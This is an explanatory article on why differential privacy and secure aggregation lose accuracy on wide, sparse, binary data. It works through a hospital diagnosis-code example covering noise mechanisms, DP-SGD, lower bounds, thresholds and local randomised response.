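# Why differential privacy and secure aggregation reduce accuracy on high-dimensional, sparse and binary data

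## What do differential privacy and secure aggregation do to a wide binary dataset?

Differential privacy (DP) guarantees that adding or removing one person's record only slightly changes the probability of any output of a computation. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006, and the US Census Bureau, Apple and Google have since used it. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets a server compute the sum of many parties' numbers without seeing any individual number. Engineers often combine the two in federated learning, where phones or hospitals train a shared model without pooling their raw data. Both techniques work well for a few totals over a large population, but they reduce accuracy far more on tables with thousands of columns and nearly all zeros, such as tables of diagnosis codes, genetic variants or the words in a message.

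A statistic can reveal private information about a person without naming them. *Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) gives the example of a company with 25 employees that announces an average salary of $500,000, then hires Rick and updates the average to $505,000. Anyone can work out from the two averages that Rick earns $630,000. Rewording exact answers doesn't remove this risk, so differential privacy relies on random noise.

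### The running example

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients and a list of 10,000 diagnosis codes. Each patient has one record, a row of 10,000 yes/no entries with a 1 for every diagnosis the patient has had and a 0 everywhere else. No record has more than 20 ones. If every patient reaches that limit, the table holds 200,000 ones among its 100 million entries, an average of 20 patients per code. The counts vary widely, though. Thousands of patients may have high blood pressure, while many codes apply to only one or two patients, or none. The hospital wants to publish either the number of patients with each code or a model that predicts an outcome from the codes. It sets its privacy parameters at epsilon = 1 and delta = 0.00001.

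### What the two parameters mean

Call the hospital's table D, and let D′ be the same table with one patient's record added or removed. D and D′ are neighbours. A randomised computation M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

If epsilon is 1 and we ignore delta, adding or removing one patient's record changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 2.7. A smaller epsilon gives stronger privacy, and when epsilon and delta are both zero, the output cannot depend on the data at all.

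Delta allows for a small chance that the privacy guarantee fails. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues, 2025) shows why it has to be tiny. A procedure that picks one of n patients at random and publishes their full record still satisfies differential privacy once delta exceeds 1/n. For the hospital, 1/n is 0.0001, only ten times the chosen delta. In the worst case, where each patient's record has a probability delta of being completely exposed, the expected number of exposed patients is 0.1.

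The guarantee also depends on how neighbouring datasets are defined. Some papers define neighbours by replacing one record with another. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so the same computation can have double the epsilon under that definition, as Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021) point out in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*. Two papers that both report epsilon = 1 may therefore offer different protection. The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. Here each patient has one row; if a patient had a row per visit, the same mathematics would protect each visit rather than the patient. Partly because of questions like these, the US standards institute NIST commissioned guidance on judging such guarantees, which it finalised only in March 2025 (Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential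 Privacy Guarantees*).

### From sensitivity to noise

The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity of the result, which is the most that one record can change it. For a result with many numbers, the L1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, and the L2 norm takes the square root of the sum of their squares. One patient changes a single count by at most 1, so a count has a sensitivity of 1 in either norm. If patients can have at most 20 diagnoses, one patient changes at most 20 of the 10,000 counts by 1 each, so the full list has an L1 sensitivity of 20 and an L2 sensitivity of √20, about 4.5. Sensitivity is a worst case over all possible tables, so the limit of 20 has to hold for every possible patient, not only those in the current records.

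The Laplace mechanism adds independent random noise to each number, drawn from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and exponentially falling sides. The scale of the distribution is the L1 sensitivity divided by epsilon. Karmitsa and colleagues give the example of a hospital table with three patients who have a disease and a neighbouring table with two. With epsilon = 1, the scale is 1, and the probability density of publishing the number 4 is ½e⁻¹ for the first table and ½e⁻² for the second. The ratio is e, the largest the definition allows. No other output gives a larger ratio, because moving the peak by one unit never changes the height of the curve by more than a factor of e.

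The Gaussian mechanism draws its noise from the normal distribution, uses the L2 sensitivity instead, and needs a delta above zero. The noise multiplier is the standard deviation of the noise divided by the sensitivity. The usual formula for it is √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, though tighter calculations allow a smaller value. The formula comes from *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014), and its proof covers epsilon below 1, so the hospital's epsilon is right at the edge of that range. For the hospital, the formula gives a multiplier of about 4.8.

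For the list of counts, the Laplace mechanism adds noise with a scale of 20 to every code, which is a standard deviation of about 28. The Gaussian mechanism's standard deviation is about 22. It is lower only because Gaussian noise depends on L2 sensitivity, which grows with the square root of the number of diagnoses per patient, while Laplace noise depends on L1 sensitivity, which grows in proportion to that number. By the formula above, Laplace noise would be smaller for a limit of 11 diagnoses or fewer. With either mechanism, the noise is as large as the average count.

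After the noisy counts are released, the hospital or anyone else can round them, set negative ones to zero or fit a model to them with no further loss of privacy, as long as nobody goes back to the original records. This property is called post-processing.

### One step of private training

Unlike a list of counts, which needs one release, training a model needs thousands, because stochastic gradient descent repeatedly takes a random sample of records, computes the gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest) and moves the model's weights a little the other way. Adding noise only to the finished weights would generally ruin the model, because nobody has a tight bound on how far one record can shift them and the noise would have to cover the worst case. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) therefore presents DP-SGD, which limits each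 record's influence at every step.

Suppose the hospital wants to predict readmission with logistic regression, with one weight per code and all weights starting at zero. (The intercept makes no difference to the argument, so leave it out.) A step goes like this:

1. Draw a random sample in which each record has a 1% chance of inclusion, so about 100 patients.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each patient. For logistic regression it is the predicted probability minus the true outcome, times the record. Every prediction starts at 0.5, so a readmitted patient with 20 diagnoses has a gradient of −0.5 at those 20 codes and 0 at the other 9,980. Its L2 norm is 0.5 × √20, about 2.24.
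3. Clip. If the norm is above the clipping norm C, scale the whole gradient down until its norm equals C. With C = 1 the entries of −0.5 shrink to about −0.22.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of the noise multiplier times C to every one of the 10,000 coordinates, including those where the whole sample has zeros.
5. Divide by 100, multiply by the learning rate and subtract the result from the weights.

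Clipping has to happen record by record here so that the sum has a known sensitivity, C. Ordinary deep learning often clips too, but it can clip the average. Each step uses some of the privacy budget, and privacy accounting adds up the total. For a 1% sample, a noise multiplier of 4, the hospital's delta and 10,000 steps, Abadi and colleagues calculate an epsilon of about 1.26, slightly over the hospital's budget. In step 4, that multiplier adds noise with a standard deviation of 4 to each coordinate, while the patient in the example contributes 0.22.

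### How masks cancel

So far the hospital has had all the records in one place. Now suppose each patient's record stays on the patient's phone, and a server collects the gradients. The non-zero entries of the gradient in step 2 are the patient's diagnoses, so a server that receives a single gradient can read them off. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes the same leak for phone keyboards, where the non-zero entries can reveal which words somebody typed.

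The server only needs the sum, however. In secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a random number that one of them adds and the other subtracts. All arithmetic is modulo m, where m is the number of values that a masked number can take, so results wrap round like hours on a clock. Here are three clinics that want the total number of patients with one code, with m = 16:

| Clinic | True count | Masks | Number it sends |
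|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +11 (with B), +6 (with C) | 20 mod 16 = 4 |
| B | 0 | −11 (with A), +13 (with C) | 2 |
| C | 2 | −6 (with A), −13 (with B) | −17 mod 16 = 15 |

The server adds the masked values 4, 2 and 15 to get 21, which is 5 modulo 16, the same as the sum of the true counts, 3 + 0 + 2. The server learns nothing about clinic A's count from the 4, because the masks are uniformly random and any count from 0 to 15 could have produced it with equal probability. For a whole gradient, the clients mask each coordinate this way. The practical protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues is more complex, mostly because phones drop out partway through and leave masks that don't cancel. The remaining clients hold shares of the missing secrets, which the server can use to reconstruct those masks.

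### What the sum still gives away

The masks in secure aggregation cancel completely, so the server gets the exact total for each code. If the server collects the 10,000 code counts on Monday and again on Tuesday, after one new patient has joined, it can subtract one list from the other to get that patient's complete record, all 20 diagnoses, without breaking any cryptography.

Rahman, Adarbah and colleagues (2026), in *HIV-PrivFed*, a study of HIV risk prediction across 13 European cities, insist on separating these protections because secure aggregation stops the server from inspecting one client's update, while only differential privacy limits what a result reveals about one record. Combining many users' updates does hide individuals to some extent. Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, measured this effect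 using mutual information, which quantifies how much one variable reveals about another. The leak about a user's data shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of users. With 20 users it was below 5% of the information in a batch of training images, though it grew with the number of training rounds. But their theory assumes that all users' data come from the same distribution, and mutual information is an average, so it can be small even when the only patient with a rare diagnosis stands out in the total. Differential privacy covers that patient because its guarantee holds for every record.

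### Who adds the noise

Differential privacy does not itself limit who sees the raw data. In the central setting, a trusted curator collects all the records and adds noise once, to the result. In the local setting, people trust nobody with their raw data, so each person randomises their own before sending it. Karmitsa and colleagues compare the two on a survey of 1,000 people about a medical condition that 600 of them have. In the local version, each person flips a coin, answers truthfully on heads, and on tails flips again to choose the answer. This satisfies differential privacy with epsilon = ln 3, about 1.1. The analyst can correct for the bias the coins introduce, but the estimate of the 600 cases still has a standard deviation of about 27 people. If a curator added Laplace noise at the same epsilon, the standard deviation would be about 1.3.

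Distributed differential privacy gets most of the accuracy of the central model without a trusted curator. Each client adds a small share of the noise, and secure aggregation shows the server only the noisy sum. The variances of independent noise add up, so for 10,000 patients' phones to produce total noise with a standard deviation of 22 on each code, each phone needs to add noise with a standard deviation of only 0.22. That is much too little to hide a 1 in a single message, but secure aggregation masks each message. If every phone had to add the full 22 itself, as in the local setting, the noise on the total would have a standard deviation of 2,200. The privacy guarantee depends on enough clients adding their share, and because the masks work on whole numbers, rounding and wrap-around introduce further errors.

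Even when all of this goes perfectly, the result is about as accurate as the central setting, so we can look there for the causes of the remaining error. The hospital's table is difficult because it is wide, sparse and binary. It is wide because it has many features relative to its records. Khanna, Raff and Inkawhich (2024), in *SoK*, a review of private linear models, reserve "high-dimensional" for data with more features than records, and the hospital, with 10,000 of each, is right at that threshold. The table is sparse because at most 20 of a record's 10,000 entries are active. Sparse records give sparse gradients like the one in step 2, which are different from a sparse model, one whose weights are mostly zero. Because the table is binary, each entry is 0 or 1, so a feature that few patients have can only add up to a small number. These properties interact, but they reduce accuracy in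 different ways, so it is easier to take them one at a time, starting with width.

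## Why does the error grow with the number of features?

DP-SGD clips each patient's gradient to a length of at most C, however many weights the model has. It then adds independent noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum of the clipped gradients, where σ is the noise multiplier. Each coordinate contributes σ²C² to the expected squared length of the noise, so over d coordinates the noise vector is about σC√d long. With 100 times as many features, the noise is ten times as long, but the limit on each patient's gradient stays the same.

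### One step with a batch of 1,000

Suppose the hospital trains the same logistic regression, with 10,000 weights, a clipping norm of 1 and a noise multiplier of 4, on batches of about 1,000 patients instead of 100. (Larger batches use more epsilon per step. By the analysis of Abadi and colleagues, 100 of these steps use roughly as much as 10,000 steps with a batch of 100.) The noise on the sum of the gradients has a length of about 4 × √10,000 = 400. The sum itself has a length of at most 1,000, which it reaches only if all the gradients point in the same direction. Dividing by 1,000 gives an average gradient with a length of at most 1 and noise with a length of 0.4.

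| Features | Longest possible average gradient | Length of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 4 |

All three rows have the same epsilon. Extra features increase the noise, but as Zhang and Xie (2026) point out in *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?*, they leave the privacy loss unchanged if the noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps stay fixed.

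The table overstates the length of the summed gradient, because the gradients of patients with different diagnoses don't all point in the same direction. If they pointed in unrelated directions, their sum would be only about √1,000, or 32, long, and the noise would be more than 12 times as long. Real data fall between these two cases.

The length matters because it affects how much each step of gradient descent can lower the loss. Suppose the slope of the loss can't change faster than some fixed rate. A step along the average gradient g plus noise z then lowers the loss in proportion to |g|², but it can also overshoot, and the possible overshoot grows with |g|² + |z|². A smaller learning rate reduces both the overshoot and the progress. At the best learning rate, the guaranteed improvement is |g|²/(|g|² + |z|²) of what it would be without noise. In the hospital's model, this is 86% with the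 longest possible gradient and about 0.6% with unrelated gradients.

Almost all of the noise is perpendicular to the true gradient. Along the gradient, or any other single direction fixed in advance, the noise on the sum has a standard deviation of 4 however many features there are. If the hospital knew the gradient's direction, it could measure the slope along that line alone and ignore the other 9,999 dimensions. But the direction depends on the patients' records, so finding it uses up privacy budget too. For some data, a better algorithm can find the direction using little of the budget, but there is a proof that no algorithm can do so for all data. The proof is easiest to follow for a simpler task than training.

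### Publishing thousands of averages

Suppose the hospital publishes the share of patients who have each code, with no limit for now on the number of diagnoses per patient. Replacing one patient's record can change all d shares by 1/n each, where n is the number of patients. The L1 sensitivity is therefore d/n, and the L2 sensitivity is √d/n. *The Cost of Privacy* (Cai, Wang and Zhang, 2019) gives the L2 sensitivity as 2R√d/n for entries clipped to between −R and R. Here 2R is the width of the range, which is 1 for a yes/no entry.

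For the hospital, the L2 sensitivity is 100/10,000 = 0.01. The Gaussian mechanism multiplies this by about 4.8, so each share gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.048, equivalent to 480 patients. The L1 sensitivity is 1, so the Laplace mechanism adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.4, even though a share can't exceed 1.

The Laplace mechanism does so badly because it provides pure differential privacy, in which delta is zero. The Gaussian mechanism provides approximate differential privacy, in which delta is above zero. With pure privacy the error grows in proportion to d, and with approximate privacy it grows in proportion to √d. Steinke and Ullman (2015), in *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy*, set out how many records each one needs for an average error of α: about d/(αε) for pure privacy and √(d·log(1/δ))/(αε) for approximate privacy. These are the figures for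 the hospital's epsilon and delta and an error of 0.1, leaving out constant factors:

| Features | Records needed, pure privacy | Records needed, approximate privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 340 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 3,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 34,000 |

Correcting the largest errors helps a little. With independent noise on 10,000 shares, the worst error is around four standard deviations. Steinke and Ullman describe an algorithm that adds Gaussian noise and then privately finds and repairs the least accurate shares. If every share has to be accurate, this reduces one factor in the number of records needed from √(log d) to √(log log d), or from 3 to 1.5 for 10,000 features, but the factor of √d remains.

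### Why accurate averages give somebody away

Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2014), in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy*, proved that the √d factor is unavoidable in general. Any algorithm with approximate differential privacy needs about √d records, up to logarithmic factors, to estimate d yes/no frequencies even to within one third. Without privacy, about log d records are enough to estimate a population's frequencies that accurately.

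Their proof uses fingerprinting codes, a tool against piracy. *Differential Privacy and Sublinear Time are Incompatible Sometimes* (Blocki, Fichtenberger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a publisher who sends watermarked advance copies to the press. Several recipients might average their copies to blur the marks, and the publisher wants to identify at least one of them. A fingerprinting code makes this possible by hiding a string of bits in each copy, as long as the pirated copy keeps every bit that is the same in all the colluders' copies.

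Bun and colleagues treat each person's record as one of these hidden strings and the private algorithm as the pirate. The argument runs as follows, using a code by Gábor Tardos:

1. For each column, pick a secret frequency p, usually close to 0 or 1. Give each person a 1 in that column with probability p.
2. Run the private algorithm on the table. Suppose it gets every column's frequency right to within one third.
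3. Round each answer to 0 or 1. If everybody has a 1 in some column, the true frequency is 1, the answer is at least 2/3, and it rounds to 1. If everybody has a 0, it rounds to 0. The rounded answers therefore obey the rule for pirated copies.
4. Give each person a score. In every column where the rounded answer is 1, a person with a 1 gains √((1 − p)/p) points and a person with a 0 loses √(p/(1 − p)). A match on a rare 1 earns the most.
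5. Accuse anyone whose score is very high.

Someone whose record was not in the table has an expected score of zero, because the gains and losses balance exactly, and the standard deviation of that score is at most √d. The answers have to follow the participants' bits wherever those bits all agree, which makes the participants' scores add up to an amount proportional to d. The n participants therefore score about d/n on average, up to a constant factor. If n is much smaller than √d, then d/n is much larger than √d, and the participants' scores stand out from those of people outside the table.

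If the answers are accurate at least two thirds of the time, the procedure accuses somebody nearly that often, so at least one participant is accused with a probability of order 1/n. If that person's record is replaced with a blank one, the code ensures that the procedure accuses them with a probability far below 1/n. But the accusation is post-processing of the private answers, so under differential privacy its probability can't fall by much more than a factor of e^ε, plus a delta that is far below 1/n. An algorithm this accurate on so few records therefore can't be differentially private.

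The theorem describes how the requirement grows with d, but it doesn't set an exact threshold for a particular table. With the unoptimised constants in Tardos's construction, 10,000 columns are enough to trace people in a table of only about four records, although √d is 100. The tracing is realistic, though, and closely resembles a 2008 attack in which Homer and colleagues used published genetic frequencies to work out whether a particular person's DNA was part of a study.

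Two further steps turn this into the formula in the table above. To handle smaller errors, Bun and colleagues pad a small table with many copies of a publicly known record. An algorithm that is accurate to within α on the padded table is accurate to within a larger error on the original, so the number of records needed grows in proportion to 1/α. To handle smaller values of δ, Steinke and Ullman copy each person's record about log(1/δ)/ε times. The algorithm still gives each group of copies some privacy, and tracing works on the smaller number of distinct people, which gives the factor of √(log(1/δ)). The resulting bound matches what simple noise achieves for average error, up to a constant.

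### Privacy error and sampling error

So far, error has meant the distance from the table's own averages. A hospital often wants to know about the wider population, and then there is an error even without privacy, because its patients are only a sample. Cai and colleagues worked out the smallest worst-case error for both together. For features with a bounded spread, the squared error added up over d averages is of the order

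d/n + d²·log(1/δ)/(n²ε²).

The d/n term is ordinary sampling error, and Cai and colleagues call the rest the "cost of privacy". The privacy term is larger when d·log(1/δ)/(nε²) is above 1. This ratio is about 11.5 for the hospital, which would need about 115,000 patients to bring it down to 1. Adding patients shrinks the privacy term faster than the sampling term, since ten times as many patients divide the sampling term by 10 and the privacy term by 100. For linear regression with d weights, Cai and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form without the logarithm.

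### The same limit on training

Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved the corresponding result for training. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the weights with the lowest total loss on the training records, and the excess risk is the private model's total loss minus the lowest possible total loss. In the worst case, the excess risk is at least of order √d/ε with approximate privacy and d/ε with pure privacy. These bounds assume that the loss on one record changes by at most 1 when the weights move a distance of 1, and that the set of allowed weights has a diameter of 1. For other values, the bounds scale in proportion to both the maximum change in loss and the diameter.

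The proof uses a training problem that amounts to publishing averages. The loss on a record is minus the inner product of the weights and the record, and the weights have a length of at most 1. The best weights point in the direction of the sum of all the records, so a model close to the best one reveals the direction of the column averages, which somebody could use to trace a participant. Bassily and colleagues also show that a noisy version of gradient descent achieves the √d/ε error up to logarithmic factors, so the √d in DP-SGD doesn't come from a flaw in that particular method.

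For the hospital, √d/ε is 100, which is 0.01 per patient across 10,000 patients, before scaling. One patient's gradient in logistic regression can have a length of up to √20, about 4.5. If the allowed weights form a ball just large enough for 20 weights of size 1, its diameter is about 9. Multiplying the three numbers gives an error bound of about 0.4 per patient, leaving out constants and logarithms. This bound isn't very useful, because a model that predicts a probability of 0.5 for everyone has a loss of only 0.69.

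The limit on the total error is lower, of order d/(nε²), if the loss has at least a fixed amount of upward curvature in every direction. Logistic regression on rare codes doesn't have this property on its own, because changing a weight that affects only two patients barely changes the average loss.

### What the bounds mean for sparse records

The formula for approximate privacy requires about 3,400 records for 10,000 features and an error of 0.1. The hospital has 10,000 records, so the bound doesn't rule out a private list of shares with errors of 0.1. That list would be useless, because the average code has a share of 0.002. If the hospital published 0 for every code without looking at any records, the average error would be only 0.002. The error would exceed 0.1 only for codes that more than 1,000 patients have, and there are fewer than 200 of those because the table contains 200,000 ones.

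To tell the average code's frequency from zero, the hospital needs an error of perhaps 0.001. The same formula then gives 340,000 records, but it is too pessimistic for this table. The lower bound means that every private algorithm fails on at least one table, and the tables in these proofs are very different from the hospital's. Bun and colleagues draw their secret frequencies symmetrically around one half, so a typical record has ones in half of its columns, like a patient with 5,000 diagnoses. Bassily and colleagues use records in which every entry is either 1/√d or −1/√d, with no zeros.

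The error can therefore be lower than the bounds when the data has more structure. For example, a few of the model's weights may matter far more than the rest. Mangold, Bellet and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Private Empirical Risk Minimization by Greedy Coordinate Descent*, use this by updating one weight at a time. Their algorithm adds Laplace noise to every coordinate of the gradient, releases only the position of the largest noisy value, then updates that weight with a noisy step. The largest of d Laplace draws grows with log d, which is about 9 for 10,000 features, while √d is 100. In favourable cases the error depends on log d, but if the useful information is spread evenly over the weights, it again grows polynomially with d.

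According to Zhang and Xie, updating only some of the weights helps if the squared length of the gradient on the frozen weights is smaller than the squared length of the noise that freezing them avoids. In their motivating experiment, 10% of the coordinates accounted for 86.4% of the gradient's squared length.

Averages can also be sparse. If at most 20 of 10,000 averages are non-zero, an algorithm that Cai and colleagues analyse replaces d in the privacy term with roughly 20 × log d, or about 184. Their lower bound has only about log(ε/δ), or 11.5, in place of the 184, so whether another algorithm could do better at the hospital's delta is an open question. But sparse records don't imply sparse averages. Each patient has at most 20 codes, but different patients have different codes, so thousands of the hospital's shares can be above zero.

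If the hospital uses the limit of 20 diagnoses per patient, replacing one record with another can change at most 40 shares, 20 for the old record and 20 for the new one. The L2 sensitivity then falls from √d/n to √40/n, and the noise on each share falls from 0.048 to 0.0031, a factor of about 16. (If neighbouring tables differ by one added or removed record instead, the noise is 0.0022.) The hospital doesn't need a private method to find this limit, because it holds for every possible patient. The limit doesn't make the records untraceable. *On Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) extends the tracing argument to records with only k non-zero entries, and the usual version is the special case k = d. Even with the limit, the noise of 0.0031 is about one and a half times the average share of 0.002, and about 15 times the true share for a code that only two patients have.

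## Why are rare 0/1 features lost first?

Every count in a private list gets the same amount of noise, whether thousands of patients have the code or nobody does. The noise barely changes the counts of common codes, but it can be larger than the count of a rare one.

The usual formula gave the hospital a noise multiplier of 4.8, which is more than it needs. *Exact Privacy Analysis of the Gaussian Sparse Histogram Mechanism* (Karrer, Kifer and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact condition that Gaussian noise has to meet. For the hospital's epsilon and delta, the multiplier is 3.73. With the limit of 20 diagnoses, the L2 sensitivity is 4.47, so each count gets noise with a standard deviation of 3.73 × 4.47, or about 17 patients.

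With this noise, a code with 2,000 patients might be reported as 1,985 or 2,020. A code with 10 patients might be reported as 27 or −7, and so could easily a code with none. The average error is about 13 patients per code, or 133,000 over all 10,000 codes. The table holds 200,000 diagnoses, so reporting zero for every code would give a total error only one and a half times as large.

Without the limit of 20 diagnoses, the noise on each count would be about 373. *Better Gaussian Mechanism using Correlated Noise* (Lebeda, 2024) shows how to cut this to about 188. Every 0/1 entry differs from one half by exactly one half, so one patient can change the difference between a count and half the number of patients by only one half. Lebeda's mechanism adds noise to these differences, then uses a single noisy estimate of half the number of patients to convert them all back into counts. This doesn't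 help with sparse records, because a record with 20 ones is much closer to all zeros than to all halves. *Some Constructions of Private, Efficient, and Optimal K-Norm and Elliptic Gaussian Noise* (Joseph and Yu, 2023) derives the best shape of Gaussian noise for records with at most k ones, and the gain over ordinary noise shrinks as k falls.

### Why yes/no data makes it worse

All 10,000 patients have a blood pressure, so every record adds to that column's sum. In a yes/no column, only patients with a 1 add to the sum, and each adds exactly 1. Rare codes also vary little from patient to patient. If a share p of patients has a code, the variance of its column is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for a code with 2,000 patients and about 0.001 for a code with 10.

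Analysts often divide each column by its standard deviation so that rare and common features have equal weight. For the 10-patient code, this turns each 1 into about 32. If at least 20 codes are this rare, a single patient could have 20 of them, so the L2 sensitivity rises from 4.47 to about 141 and the noise rises to about 528. In patient counts, the noise on the 10-patient code is still 17. For the 2,000-patient code, where each 1 became 2.5, the noise is now 211. Rescaling therefore makes the common code's count less accurate without helping the rare one, and the hospital would also have to use some of its privacy budget to estimate the standard deviations.

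*PLAN* (Aumüller, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) gets some benefit from a milder rescaling. For 0/1 data, it divides each column by its standard deviation raised to the power of two thirds, rather than by the standard deviation itself. It then privately finds a length that most of the rescaled records don't exceed and clips longer records to it, so the noise doesn't have to be scaled to the longest possible record. On synthetic data with 4,096 records, where some features had a 50% chance of being 1 and the others a 1% chance, the method was more accurate than an earlier one that treats all features alike. Its advantage grew with the share of 1% features.

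The results on real data were less clear. The Kosarak dataset records which of 27,983 web pages each of 75,462 users of a Hungarian news portal visited. On this dataset, the new method was better only with a fairly large privacy budget. With the smaller budgets tested, which start at an epsilon of about 2.5 at the hospital's delta, the data no longer met the method's assumptions. On shopping records with 1,657 product categories, the method had a slight advantage. The accuracy proof for yes/no data also requires each feature to have a variance of at least 1/d^(2/5). With 10,000 codes, that means at least about 258 patients per code, so the proof doesn't cover rare codes.

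### When a zero turns into a positive count

Suppose 4,000 of the hospital's codes apply to nobody. After noise is added, about 2,000 of them have positive counts, averaging 13. A reader of the list can't tell them from codes that 13 patients really have.

The hospital can clean up the list without weakening the privacy guarantee, since this is post-processing. Rounding to whole numbers is harmless, because it moves each count by at most one half. Setting negative counts to zero halves the average error on the empty codes, but it introduces a bias. Before this step, the positive and negative errors largely cancel in the sum, and the error in the total of 200,000 has a standard deviation of about 1,700. Afterwards, only the positive errors remain on the empty codes, and they add about 26,600 diagnoses that don't exist.

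*Bias and Variance of Post-processing in Differential Privacy* (2020) traces the bias in such adjusted counts to the requirement that they not be negative. *Observations on the Bias of Nonnegative Mechanisms for Differential Privacy* (2021) proves that, with Laplace noise, no rule for removing negative counts is unbiased. An unbiased rule would have to average zero for an empty code, and an output that can't be negative averages zero only if it is always zero. But Laplace noise can turn any true count into any value, so a rule that always returned zero for an empty code would return zero for every other code too.

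The size of the bias depends on how large the counts are compared with the noise. *Integer Subspace Differential Privacy* (2022) tested a private release of US county populations 1,000 times. No county's count was ever negative, so requiring nonnegative counts had no effect, but the hospital's counts are much closer to zero.

### How high a threshold has to be

The hospital can also delete every count below some threshold. The largest of 10,000 independent Gaussian errors is around √(2 ln 10,000), or 4.3, standard deviations, so the threshold has to be about 72 patients to remove nearly all the false codes. Even if all 10,000 codes were empty, there would be only about an 8% chance of one passing. This is what happens to codes of different sizes:

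| Patients with the code | Chance of a negative noisy count | Average count after setting negatives to zero | Chance of passing a threshold of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6.7 | 0.0008% |
| 1 | 48% | 7.2 | 0.001% |
| 10 | 27% | 12.8 | 0.01% |
| 20 | 12% | 20.9 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0% | 100 | 95% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 2,000 | 100% |

The table holds only 200,000 diagnoses, so at most 2,777 of the 10,000 codes can have 72 or more patients. The threshold also biases published counts upward. A code with 50 patients passes about 9% of the time, and when it does, its published count is at least 22 too high.

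The threshold has to rise with the logarithm of the number of possible codes, which is a problem for data like search queries, where nobody can list all the possibilities. A sparse histogram avoids this by dropping every code with a true count of zero before adding noise, so a false code can never appear. But then, if a code appears, somebody must have it. The threshold therefore has to be high enough that a code with a single patient almost never passes, and delta bounds the tiny chance that it does. According to *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (2026), the method goes back to a 2009 analysis of search logs and has become popular in private database systems.

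*A Unifying Privacy Analysis Framework for Unknown Domain Algorithms in Differential Privacy* (2023) gives a formula for the threshold with Gaussian noise. For the hospital, this threshold is about 83 patients, regardless of the number of possible codes. According to Karrer and colleagues' exact calculation, the hospital can use it without adding more noise. With only 10,000 codes, though, the ordinary threshold is lower, at 72.

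Karrer and colleagues also applied their method to a table that Facebook had released to researchers, which counts how many users viewed or shared each web address. The table splits the counts by month, country, age and other categories, so each address needs 33,201 rows, even if people viewed it in only one country in one month. The noise on the view counts has a standard deviation of 2,228, because the privacy guarantee covers users who each contributed up to 51,914 views. A sparse histogram with the same noise would need a threshold of 13,948 views. Out of roughly 200 billion rows, about 38 million for US users had noisy counts above 14,022, a slightly higher threshold.

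*A Privacy Preserving Algorithm to Release Sparse High-Dimensional Histograms* (Li, Karwa and colleagues, 2018) shows that a threshold can remove very small counts almost every time. In the version it analyses, which uses Laplace noise, a count of 1 is kept with probability delta/2, or one in 200,000 at the hospital's delta.

### Pairs of codes

Doctors often want to know how many patients have a combination of diagnoses, such as diabetes and kidney disease. There are about 50 million possible pairs among 10,000 codes, and a patient with 20 diagnoses has 190 of them. The L2 sensitivity of the full list of pair counts is √190, or about 13.8, so the noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 51.

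That is only three times the noise on the single codes, but the counts are much smaller. All the patients together have 1.9 million pairs, an average of 0.04 patients per possible pair, while the total absolute noise is about 2 billion. An ordinary threshold would have to be about 306 patients to remove nearly all the false pairs. A sparse histogram lowers the threshold to about 274. Either way, the hospital could publish almost nothing except the most common combinations.

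Combinations of more features have even smaller counts. Li and colleagues consider a histogram with one cell for every possible complete record, which means 2^p cells for p yes/no features. With 10,000 codes, nearly every patient would probably be alone in a cell, and a threshold that removes counts of 1 would leave the histogram almost empty. Li and colleagues therefore select and merge features first, so that more patients share each cell.

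Another option is to publish synthetic data, which are artificial records with statistics similar to the real ones. Many methods that adapt synthetic data to an analyst's questions have to store the full histogram, as *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Private Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) points out, so they can't handle data this wide. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) found small differences in how well two other methods preserved combinations of four and five columns, but its test tables were far narrower than the hospital's. One of them, the Adult census table, has about 15 columns.

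### When each phone randomises its own record

Rare codes fare much worse in the local setting. The server knows which phones have sent a report, so the replacement definition of neighbours applies. As Lebeda (2023) explains in *Differentially Private Release of Sparse and Skewed Data*, this definition keeps the contents of a record private but not its existence.

Replacing one record with another can change up to 40 bits. In the central setting, this only raises the noise on each count from 17 to 24. In the local setting, the phone can use randomised response, Stanley Warner's 1965 technique, which was the basis of the coin-flip survey. For each of the 10,000 codes, the phone reports the true bit with probability p and the opposite bit otherwise. Changing one bit of the record changes the probability of any report by a factor of at most p/(1 − p), so changing 40 bits changes it by a factor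 of at most (p/(1 − p))^40, which must not exceed e^ε. With ε = 1, each bit gets a budget of 1/40, or 0.025, which makes p about 0.506.

Almost half the reported bits are therefore wrong. A phone whose owner has 20 diagnoses reports about 4,900 ones, and only about 10 of those are real. About 4,938 of the 10,000 phones report a 1 for a code that nobody has, and about 4,963 report a 1 for a code that 2,000 patients have. These totals vary randomly with a standard deviation of 50, twice the difference between them.

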